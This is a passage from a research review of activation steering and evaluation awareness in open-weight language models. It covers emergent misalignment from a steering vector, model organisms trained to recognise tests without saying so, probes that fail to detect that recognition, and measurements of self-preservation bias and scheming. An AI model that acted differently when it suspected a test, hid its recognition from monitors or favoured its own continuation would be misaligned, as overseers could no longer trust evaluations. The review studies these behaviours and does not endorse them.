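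Nadaf also reports the best result over many layers and strengths, including weak ones, which made average harm unlikely to appear. Tan et al. and Braun count any drop in the score gap as a reversal, even if the model still chooses the same answer, whereas Nadaf counts correct answers. A reversal on a third of questions therefore doesn't mean that a third of answers got worse. A fair comparison of the two kinds of vector would require publishing the function-vector results question by question.

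### Changes to other behaviours

Little evidence exists about the side effects of function vectors, and the measured effects are closely related to the task, like the whole-sentence translations that Todd and colleagues saw. Opiełka and colleagues found that vectors from Spanish examples pushed the larger models towards French answers almost as strongly as vectors from French examples did. The test prompts contained translations into French, so the vector seems to have carried a general signal to answer in a foreign language, and the prompt determined which one.

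In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of steering vectors on a much larger scale. They listed 67 behaviours, such as concision, showing initiative and disclosing uncertainty, and built a difference-of-averages vector for each in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. For each of these vectors, the researchers found the widest range of strengths that left the text intact, and generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths in that range. Another model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

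Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Many of these effects were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of steering strengths, but the largest tenth exceeded 0.76 points in the two larger models. Random vectors changed the scores by about 0.007.

The count somewhat exaggerates the variety of side effects. About 64% of the variation follows a single pattern, with longer, more elaborate answers at one end and shorter ones at the other. A vector that makes answers longer may register as more initiative, deeper explanation and less concision, so one side effect is arguably counted three times. Overlapping definitions don't seem to explain the pattern, however, because it accounts for much less of the variation in unsteered text.

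Cosine similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. It can't predict them well even in principle, because it is symmetric, whereas the effect of steering towards A on B often differs from the effect of steering towards B on A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure reduced thoroughness. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

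Ong and colleagues' own forecast works better. They fit a matrix $W$ that predicts later activations from earlier ones on unsteered text, and train a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$. The forecast effect of vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is then

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

This forecast got the direction right for 68% to 78% of the effects in the top tenth by predicted size, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Developers can use it to choose which behaviours to test, but it is wrong too often to replace the tests.

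### Losses of general ability

Steering can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks, and developers can limit this by steering less strongly. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested contrastive steering vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj set a maximum acceptable loss on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, chose the strength that changed the behaviour most within that limit, and then tested that same strength on new questions.

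The effects on behaviour carried over well to new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between old and new. Preserving ability was harder. When ability was allowed to drop by at most one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings passed both the behaviour and ability tests on new questions. The share rose to 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with five.

Some failures at the one-point limit probably reflect noise, because Raj applies the limit to the lower end of a confidence interval rather than to the average loss. On 1,500 questions, a vector that changed 5% of the answers, half for better and half for worse, would have a lower bound of about −1 point even though the average score stayed the same. But some settings that passed still reduced abilities outside the three benchmarks, so a developer can't assume that an untested ability is unaffected.

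### Several vectors at once

Developers may want to steer several behaviours together. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with vectors for 36 writing styles, such as formal tone, rhyme and emojis. These were also difference-of-averages steering vectors rather than task vectors. Styles that affect a whole text, like bullet points or formality, generally worked best, while rhyme and screenplay format worked badly.

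The researchers tuned each vector on short general questions and used it on two other tasks, writing emails and summarising documents. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since the two settings used different judge models and scales.

They then injected two vectors together, using the original kind of question. The table shows how far the average style score fell compared with using each vector alone, and how coherent the text was. Both scales run to 100, and the researchers counted text with a coherence score below 75 as somewhat incoherent.

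| How they combined two vectors | Qwen: style / coherence | Llama: style / coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Added after removing their overlap | −28.5 / 36.8 | −15.7 / 56.0 |
| Injected at different layers | −26.6 / 40.5 | −18.9 / 47.7 |
| Averaged at their tuned strengths | −29.9 / 47.9 | −19.9 / 65.0 |
| Averaged at equal length, layer 16 | −40.1 / 97.0 | −25.7 / 94.5 |
| Averaged at equal length, layer 20 | −20.1 / 75.9 | −22.7 / 87.6 |

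With four vectors, most methods produced little or none of the requested styles. Part of the decline comes from averaging, which gives each of two vectors half its strength and each of four a quarter, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that the vectors interfere with one another. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the overall strength as vectors are added, which would mean retuning it for every combination. The methods that don't weaken the vectors in this way mostly made the text incoherent, so there is also a trade-off between strength and coherence.

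### A narrow vector with broad effects

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying side effect. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the difference between their activations. This steering vector captures what the fine-tuning changed, unlike a task vector, which comes from a single model's response to its prompt.

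They then injected the vector into the original models at strength 3. On two benchmarks of harmful requests, the original Qwen3.5-27B gave no coherent harmful answers. The fine-tuned version gave them for 20% and 29% of requests, and the original with the vector gave them for 23% and 35%. In all six models, the vector had a larger effect than the fine-tuning it came from. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so fine-tuning on code in general doesn't explain the harmful answers.

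The vector also reproduced the side effect more faithfully than the original task. A judge model scored the irrelevant code content in Qwen3.5-27B's harmful answers on one benchmark at 40 out of 100 after fine-tuning, but 11 with the vector. A developer who looked for insecure code in the output would probably miss the broader problem.

But the comparison with fine-tuning depends heavily on the vector's strength. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of harmful answers was 0.3% at strength 1, where the vector is as large as the average change from fine-tuning. The rate rose to 37% at strength 2.5 and fell to zero at strength 5, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent. Because both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, the study mainly measures weakened refusals, which earlier researchers had also found with vectors for harmless goals such as a fixed output format. The study is weaker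 evidence that the vector gives a model bad aims in general.

### Why equal length is not equal disturbance

Researchers usually check that an effect comes from the intended concept, and not from disturbing the model in general, by injecting random vectors of the same length as controls. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) argue in *SteerCheck* that equal length is the wrong standard, because a model is much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

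They match vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on neutral prompts, which have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. If $p$ is the model's usual probability for the next token $y$ after text $x$, and $p_v$ is its probability with the vector, the disturbance is

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_v(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averaged over the neutral text, is zero if the vector changes nothing. For a small injection of strength $c$, it is roughly

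$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are in each direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $v^\top F v$ is 0.2 for a steering vector and 0.002 for a random vector of the same length. At strength 1 the steering vector causes a disturbance of 0.1 and the random one only 0.001. To disturb the model equally, the random vector must be ten times as long. At equal length, the steering vector could win simply because it disturbs the model more.

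Luo and colleagues adjust every vector's strength until $\kappa$ is between 0.09 and 0.11. They use only the neutral prompts for this, so they can't accidentally tune a vector for its effect on the behaviour. The correction isn't always large. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), random vectors matched to a vector for pain on a similar measure of disturbance were between 0.94 and 1.31 times its length.

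### Three families of comparison vectors

Luo and colleagues applied this to a contrastive steering vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. They compared it with 320 vectors from each of three families:

- **Random vectors** point in any direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, they are almost always nearly orthogonal to the steering vector.
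- **Principal-component vectors** are random combinations of the eight directions in which the model's activations vary most. They test whether any push along the model's main directions of activity would work.
- **Sign-randomised vectors** come from the same pairs of examples as the steering vector. Before averaging the differences $d_i$, the researchers flip each one with probability one half: $$v_{\text{random sign}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$ This keeps the examples and the method but scrambles which answer counts as sycophantic.

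The steering vector moved the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 on average.

| Comparison vectors | 95th percentile of their effects | Number that beat the steering vector | Share with cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Principal-component | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The researchers set a significance threshold of 1% in advance. The steering vector met this threshold against the first two families but not against the sign-randomised vectors, where the p-value was 1.6%, which would have met the more usual threshold of 5%.

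The last column explains why this comparison was so hard to pass. Suppose that all the differences were the same vector $d$. After random sign flips, their average would nearly always be some multiple of $d$, and matching the disturbance would scale it back up to roughly $d$ or $-d$. About half of the supposed controls would then be copies of the steering vector. Real differences vary, but they share enough of a direction for a milder version of this to happen. Luo and colleagues estimate the spread of the cosine similarities as

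$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

where $u$ is the direction of the steering vector, scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square. The number of examples cancels out, so collecting more of them won't solve the problem. For this vector $A$ was 0.61, close to the measured spread of 0.58. $A$ is also closely related to the agreement that Braun found in reliable vectors, so a vector that represents its behaviour consistently may have an especially hard time against sign-randomised controls.

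The failure narrows the claim about the steering vector but doesn't refute it. The four sign-randomised vectors that beat it had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 to it, so they were variants of the same direction and don't show that unrelated vectors work equally well. Reversing the steering vector also reversed the effect, to −3.90, which a general disturbance wouldn't do. Vectors with a similarity of only about 0.3 had 73% of its effect, so the evidence supports the claim that directions broadly like this one reduce sycophancy in this model, but not that this exact vector is special.

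Random vectors also had 26% of the concept vector's effect on average, so a researcher who attributed the whole change to the concept would overstate the concept's effect. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues analysed the similarities only after seeing the results.

They had also required the vector to do well on the inputs where it worked worst, and it failed this requirement against all three families. It moved the model the wrong way by 1.5 or more on at least seven of the 128 test questions. They don't know how often a good vector would meet this requirement, so the failure isn't strong evidence against the vector.

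It is possible to pass the full test. A vector that made models continue English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a vector for removing toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these three results held up under a check that allowed for a slight departure from the test's statistical assumptions. These tests also used equal numbers of positive and negative signs in each block of 16 pairs, which cancels whatever the pairs in a block have in common, so they may have been easier to pass than the sycophancy test.

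Raj's vectors also clearly outperformed random vectors of equal length, vectors from shuffled labels and vectors matched by KL divergence. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), none of 48 random vectors matched a steering vector for what a user intends by a message. Vectors from shuffled labels didn't match it either, although one had tied with it in an earlier run. Comparing a vector only with the average of its shuffled controls could hide such a tie, because shuffled vectors point away from the vector being tested about as often as towards it.

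### The right result for the wrong reason

Comparison vectors can't establish whether a vector's effect is the intended one. A vector against sycophancy should make a model correct users who are wrong, but a vector that made the model contradict everyone would also score well if tested only on mistaken users. Luo and colleagues therefore paired each prompt from a mistaken user with one in which the user was right. They tested two models with two ways of scoring answers, and the vectors improved results on the prompts from mistaken users in all four combinations. In three of the four, the models also did worse when the user was right, which suggests that the vectors partly made them disagree with users regardless of who was right.

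The result changed when people rated freely written answers. DeepSeek's vector now passed, raising the rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when users were mistaken, with no significant loss when they were correct. Qwen's vector made almost no difference. An evaluator who used only one answer format could have reached the opposite conclusion about either model.

Researchers could run the equivalent check on a vector meant to suppress a model's recognition of tests by also injecting it during ordinary requests. If the model becomes equally careless in both settings, the vector may have reduced the model's caution without suppressing its recognition of tests.

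### Whether function vectors are specific

The steering vectors in *SteerCheck* came from contrasting answers, but Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested function vectors themselves. They used English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model and past tenses in a Qwen model, with shuffled example answers in the prompts. As a benchmark, they replaced the final token's activation with the one from the unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer.

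In Llama, the function vector achieved 82% of the benchmark's effect, while other vectors of the same length achieved at most 8.5%. In Qwen, the function vector achieved 54%, while three other vectors, built with some structure rather than at random, achieved 61% to 67%. The Llama vector seems specific to its task, and the Qwen vector doesn't. However, vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, which could explain part of the Qwen result. Shih and colleagues chose one task in each model because steering worked well there, so the contrast may not hold for the two models in general.

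The successful vectors were also 26 times as long in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen, as the typical difference between the activations on correct and shuffled prompts. At that typical length, they had very little effect. Replacing the activation at only the chosen layer had less than 2% of the benchmark's effect. Hendel and colleagues had steered successfully by replacing an activation at one layer, but their test prompts contained no demonstrations. Here, the later layers could still attend to the misleading demonstrations, which may be why a single replacement wasn't enough.

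Another experiment shows more directly that a function vector can produce the right output in an unusual way. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the activation at a written state to represent a different state, without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits. The edit evidently changed something the model uses in its calculation.

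On the first version, a function vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, nearly as often as the successful edit. But its cosine similarity to that edit was only 0.25, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation where the edit worked. Shih and colleagues didn't rule out that later layers might still convert the function vector into the same state.

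## Experiments on whether open-weight models treat a prompt as a test

Researchers can't directly check whether a model took a particular prompt for a test, and knowing the prompt's source isn't enough to tell. They can ask the model afterwards, but the question may suggest the idea to it. They can also search the reasoning it writes before answering for remarks about being tested, but this misses any recognition the model doesn't write down.

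These measures can disagree badly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after each interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 had (45.5% against 12.5%). But Opus 4.6 less often volunteered that it was being tested (2.3% against 11.0%). Anyone counting only the volunteered remarks would have concluded that recognition had fallen.

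*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, a linear probe on the activations could distinguish tests from other prompts, with a best AUC above 0.7. The AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random test prompt above a random non-test prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the probe's labels mark which prompts were tests, this result shows that activations differ between tests and other prompts, but not which individual prompts the models recognised as tests. The study also compared training stages of one model, Olmo. Evaluation awareness was present in the base model, grew during supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off, while the effects of steering kept growing at every stage.

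Researchers can get around the labelling problem by building a model that shows in its output when it recognises a test. Models deliberately trained to have a known property are called model organisms, and two groups have built them for test recognition.

### A model that writes type hints during tests

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, used type hints as the visible sign. These are optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. They are harmless and easy to count, so they make a convenient stand-in for the behaviour that evaluators worry about. The training had two steps:

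1. The researchers continued the model's pretraining on two sets of documents about the model itself. One set described it as using type hints during evaluation but not during deployment. The other described it as able to recognise that a certain cue always means a test. The cue was the involvement of a fictional evaluation company.
2. They then used expert iteration, in which a model produces many answers and trains on the ones with the desired behaviour. Here that meant type hints in evaluation settings.

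The trained model wrote type hints more often in evaluation than in deployment. To suppress this, Hua and colleagues built a steering vector from contrasting prompts about whether the model was dealing with an evaluator or a real user. Injecting the vector made the model write code as it would in deployment, even when the evaluation cue was present.

The vector came from the original model, before this training, so it can't have been fitted to the link between tests and type hints. That makes the result much more useful to an evaluator, who won't know in advance which behaviours a model changes during tests. It also suggests that the new behaviour depended on some representation of evaluation that the model already had. Alternatively, a vector for "real user" might make code less formal in general. Injecting it into the original model and counting type hints would distinguish these two explanations.

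The model organism may also be easier to steer than a model that suspects tests without being trained to, because its training documents taught it one cue that always means a test, while an ordinary model has to rely on many weak hints.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues wanted a model organism that would infer from ordinary cues that it was being tested, on any subject, and without writing about it. They generated 164,470 documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on these documents.

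The model organism learned to use the marker, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested and whether it should use the marker. So the researchers collected benchmark answers that had the marker and real user conversations that lacked it. Another model removed every mention of evaluation and the marker from the reasoning. The researchers then trained the organism to prefer the edited versions.

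This mostly worked. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the organism used the marker on 99.7% of questions when the system prompt identified it as an X100 model. It described the question as test-like in its reasoning on 17% of them, half the original model's rate. Such remarks nearly disappeared outside the capability benchmarks.

It is less clear whether the marker records recognition in general. Over 3,176 prompts, the organism tended to use it where the original model wrote that a question looked like a test (rank correlation 0.42). But the correlation was slightly negative (−0.09) for remarks that the *user* might be testing the model, which the original model made mostly about harmful requests. The organism used the marker on only 5% of HarmBench, a set of such requests, and 2.8% of IFEval, a capability benchmark of free-form instructions. The organism seems to recognise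 exam-like questions, but a missing marker doesn't rule out other kinds of suspicion.

### Changing the marker with prompts and vectors

If the marker only tracked whether a prompt looked like an exam question, telling the model whether it was being evaluated should make little difference. Donnelly and colleagues added a statement to the system prompt that the interaction was an evaluation, was not an evaluation, or was a deployment. In a separate test, they injected the best of the directions they tried, a vector recomputed on Qwen3.5-27B from Hua and colleagues' contrasting prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers with the marker.

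| Dataset | No steering | Prompt: evaluation | Prompt: not evaluation | Prompt: deployment | Vector towards evaluation | Vector towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 97.9 | 100.0 | 79.1 |
| BBH | 63.2 | 83.3 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 62.6 | 37.9 |
| IFEval | 2.8 | 51.4 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 17.2 | 1.3 |
| HarmBench | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
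| EvalAwareBench | 11.7 | 70.8 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 56.4 | 0.2 |
| WildChat | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

When the prompt denied that the interaction was an evaluation, the marker nearly disappeared everywhere, including on exam questions whose format hadn't changed. The marker therefore depends on the concept of evaluation and not on format alone. Tasks in which the model acts through tools are an exception. These tasks were very different from the model's training data. On one such benchmark, about misconduct in a simulated company, the marker appeared in 0.4% of cases even when the prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation.

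The vector was much weaker on prompts with strong evidence of a test, which are the ones where an evaluator would most want it to work. Steering towards deployment cut the marker on MMLU only from 99.7% to 90.6%, compared with 0.1% for the denial. The vector nearly removed the marker where it was already rare, as on HarmBench and WildChat (a collection of real conversations).

Tuning also made the vector look better than it was, because Donnelly and colleagues chose its layers and strength partly on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. On those questions, the vector cut the marker from 98.1% to 46.6% with almost no loss of accuracy, a far larger effect than on MMLU or TruthfulQA. At a slightly higher strength, the marker fell to 29.6%, but accuracy dropped by more than seven points.

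Donnelly and colleagues conclude that vectors don't perform as well as prompts, but this depends heavily on the prompt. The vector reduced the marker more than the deployment prompt did on all 14 datasets where they compared the two. They suggest that the deployment prompt was weak because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. The denial had an unusual advantage in this organism, because training had taught the model to use the marker if it was being evaluated, and the denial stated that it wasn't. A denial may not work on a model that has learned to distrust its prompts.

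### Predicting the marker from the activations

Researchers can also check a reading against the marker. Donnelly and colleagues tested whether three kinds of method could predict the marker from activations that came before it. They built every method on the original model, so none could learn what the marker meant.

Four of the ten linear probes were directions from contrasting prompts, including Hua and colleagues' set and a pair from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.7. The other six were built from the original model's reasoning, by comparing activations just before a remark about being tested with activations before other sentences.

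The Jacobian Lens resembles the logit lens, but it first estimates what the remaining layers would do to the activation. It multiplies the activation by a matrix $J_\ell$, which holds the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final layer, and then applies the usual output layer:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a probability for every word. Donnelly and colleagues tried 22 similar scores, and the best one compared the probability of words such as "exam" and "benchmark" with that of words such as "customer" and "production".

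For the third method, they asked an activation oracle whether the model believed it was being evaluated or deployed, and compared the scores for the two answers.

All three methods worked best at the last token before the model starts its reasoning. The table gives the AUC at that token for the best version of each method and for the direction from Hua and colleagues' prompts. Triggers is a set of harmful requests with fictional details that hint at a test. The last column is recalculated without BBH, for reasons explained below.

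| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median | Median without BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Activation oracle | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Direction from Hua and colleagues' prompts | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

An AUC of 0.66 is too low for a useful monitor. If the scores of recognised and unrecognised tests follow two bell curves of equal width, a monitor that raises false alarms on 10% of the unrecognised prompts catches about 24% of the recognised ones. In 1,000 prompts, of which the model recognises 150 as tests, it would raise 36 correct alarms and 85 false ones. The chance that the model recognised a test rises from 15% to 30% after an alarm and falls only to 13% without one. To catch half of the recognised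 tests, the monitor would have to raise false alarms on 28% of the other prompts.

Even the 0.66 is probably too high. The BBH prompts, which pose reasoning problems, begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973. A method can therefore do well on BBH by distinguishing two kinds of prompt. Without BBH, the best probe's median falls to 0.53, close to guessing.

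The researchers also picked the best of ten probes and the best of 11 positions. As a check, they applied the same layer selection to 12 directions unrelated to evaluation. At the same position, the 95th percentile of those directions had a median AUC of 0.692, higher than the best probe's. The Jacobian Lens scored slightly above 0.692, but that was the best of 22 scores. Without oracle training, the oracle's model reached 0.580 with its own best version of the question, so the training added little.

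The four directions from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. Hua and colleagues' direction was the best for steering, but it didn't work for detection. On WildChat, injecting it moved the marker rate between 0.9% and 37.5%, while reading it from unmodified activations gave an AUC of 0.48.

### How far the failed readings generalise

Donnelly and colleagues consider their organism an easy case in some respects, because it relies on obvious cues and its answers show when it has recognized a test. A model whose answers didn't show this could be harder to read. They also caution that they tested only one organism, built from one base model with one training recipe. Replications will take a lot of work because each organism must be built and checked in several stages.

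In another respect, the test may have been harder than a real audit. The researchers built the probes on the original model and applied them to the model after extensive fine-tuning, which may have moved or weakened the representations. An auditor could build probes on the model being audited, though only with the imperfect labels described above.

The marker may also be wrong about some prompts. The methods did worst on Triggers, and the probe was also at chance on EvalAwareBench, which adds hints of a test to harmful requests. On both datasets the original model often remarked that the user might be testing it, but the organism rarely gives its marker for that kind of suspicion. If the organism's activations still represented the suspicion, a probe that correctly detected it would be scored as wrong. The low scores on these two datasets are therefore weaker evidence against the methods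 than they seem, though they don't show that the methods work.

### Removing the remarks without knowing the belief

Most open-weight models have no marker, so researchers have to rely on what the model writes. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied three 32-billion-parameter models: QwQ, Qwen3 and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in their details, with one version naming a plausible website and the other an obviously fictional one.

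A judge model extracted passages of reasoning that mentioned being tested and passages that dealt only with the task. A linear probe on each passage's average activation distinguished the two with 93% to 95% accuracy. This is much easier than predicting a hidden marker, because the probe reads activations at the words that mention testing.

To steer, Abdelnabi and Salem edited the weights instead of injecting a vector. They found the 800 rows of the models' weight matrices that pointed most nearly in the probe's direction $m$ and changed each by a multiple of it:

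$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \alpha\, m$$

A positive $\alpha$ should increase test awareness and a negative one should reduce it. The experiment then measured how often the models used a tool to carry out harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript. Each of these 150 tasks also had two versions, for example one for Stanford University and one for "Test University". All figures below are percentages.

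| Model and edit | Remarks about being tested | Harmful task, real details | Harmful task, fictional details |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, unedited | 17.7 | 36.2 | 69.7 |
| QwQ, less aware | 0.8 | 28.8 | 53.0 |
| QwQ, more aware | 57.9 | 56.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3, unedited | 22.9 | 20.1 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3, less aware | 6.2 | 41.8 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3, more aware | 44.7 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek version, unedited | 11.7 | 12.0 | 20.8 |
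| DeepSeek version, less aware | 0.9 | 9.4 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek version, more aware | 27.9 | 27.5 | 40.2 |

The edits raised or lowered the number of remarks as intended in every model, including on HarmBench, which wasn't in the probe's training data. Harmful compliance rose and fell with the number of remarks in QwQ and the DeepSeek version, but not in Qwen3, where removing the remarks roughly doubled compliance and adding them raised it only slightly.

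Abdelnabi and Salem infer that Qwen3's unstated awareness of tests had been holding back harmful actions. If so, ordinary safety tests underestimate how readily the model does harm. But Qwen3 became more compliant whether the edit increased or reduced awareness, which could also happen if any large edit weakened its refusals. The researchers allowed values of $\alpha$ five times as large for reducing awareness as for increasing it, so the awareness-reducing edits, which doubled compliance, may also have disturbed the model more. Comparing these edits with unrelated ones that disturb the model equally would show how much of the effect comes from test awareness.

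The edits also changed how often the models remarked that the scenario was hypothetical. In QwQ, the rate of these remarks fell from 32% to 7% or rose to 71%, depending on the edit. A model may be more likely to refuse a request if it treats it as a safety test, but less likely if it treats it as an exercise without consequences. All three unedited models complied more often with the fictional versions of requests, such as one for a forged transcript for Test University, which would hurt nobody. If an edit changes both ideas, its effect on compliance may depend on which idea influences the given model more.

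How harm is measured also matters. Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change after steering when a judge model scored whether the original harmful requests had been carried out. They found large differences only in the tool tasks, where a script checked whether the model had called the tool with any content. The script is more objective, but it would also count calls that the model had filled with a harmless alternative.

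A model that stops mentioning that it is being tested may still recognise the test. Donnelly and colleagues' model organism was trained to keep recognising tests while writing much less about them, and a weight edit could conceivably do the same. Donnelly and colleagues also cite work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who added and removed statements of test awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers.

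### A bias that falls whichever way the model is steered

Test recognition could also distort measurements of how a model behaves when it might be replaced. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave models benchmark scores for an old system and a better replacement, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered the same question twice, once in the role of the old system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the old system when playing that system, but switching to the new one when playing the replacement.

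Some models' reasoning mentioned that the question might be a test for this bias. If these models were hiding their bias, the true rate would be higher than the measured rate, and suppressing their test awareness should raise the measured rate. Migliarini and colleagues therefore steered two models both away from test awareness and towards it, using an intervention that followed Hua and colleagues.

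| Model | Unsteered | Away from awareness | Towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7% | 56.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 33.2% | 22.4% | 27.0% |

In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, steering in either direction lowered the rate, but the unsteered rate varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.9 points, that neither fall is convincing. In Nemotron, steering away from awareness had no effect, and steering towards it lowered the rate by 16.8 points, far more than the 1.2-point variation between runs. Suppressing awareness didn't raise the rate in either model, so Migliarini and colleagues found no evidence that the models had been concealing a larger bias.

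The Nemotron result would make sense if the model seldom recognised the test but would have answered less selfishly if it had. Keywords for test awareness appeared in only 0.8% of its unsteered outputs, and in 5.2% when the researchers steered towards test awareness. Because the unsteered rate was so low, they couldn't confirm that steering away from test awareness suppressed it. A vector that failed to suppress it would have produced the same 56.2%.

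Another possible explanation for the falls is that steering made the answers more erratic rather than less biased. A model that chose at random would keep the old system in the first role half the time and recommend the new one in the second role half the time, so its self-preservation rate would be 25%. All three of the lower rates in the table are closer to 25% than the unsteered rates are. The researchers could check this by counting how often the steered models voted against themselves in both roles. A model answering at random would also do this 25% of the time, while unsteered models rarely do.

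Adding "This is an evaluation" to the system prompt had an effect in the same direction on Qwen3-30B-Thinking, lowering its rate to 19.7%, but slightly raised the rate in the version without extended reasoning. The caveat about the reasoning model's large variation applies here too.

### Whether the vector is about tests or about pleasing researchers

A model might recognise a test and change its behaviour to protect its goals, which researchers call scheming, or to give the people running the test what they seem to want. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in GPT-OSS-20B in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*.

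They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions called features, most of them inactive on any given text. They looked for features that responded to prompts about pleasing an evaluator, such as how someone would rate an answer, and for others that responded to prompts about scheming, such as the danger of getting caught. Then they injected each kind of feature and measured test awareness.

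To measure whether the model treats a prompt as a test, Baek and colleagues gave it a passage written in the style of either an AI researcher or an ordinary user, then asked for Python code. The system prompt told the model to include type hints if it suspected an evaluation. The awareness score reflected how accurately the type hints distinguished the two styles. Features for sycophancy raised this score about as much as features for scheming did.

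The result makes it harder to infer a model's motive simply from how it responds to steering. If injecting a "scheming" feature makes a model more responsive to signs of a test, that isn't evidence of scheming, since injecting a feature for wanting good ratings does the same. The result supports Baek and colleagues' own view, that sycophancy explains the behaviour, less strongly, because similar effects don't favour either explanation. Unrelated features might also have had a similar effect.

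The awareness score is also a rough measure. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of type-hinted answers that responded to researcher-style prompts with the share of researcher-style prompts that received type hints. On a balanced set, a model that always wrote type hints would score 0.67 without distinguishing the two kinds of prompt. A feature that simply made type hints more common could therefore raise a low score.

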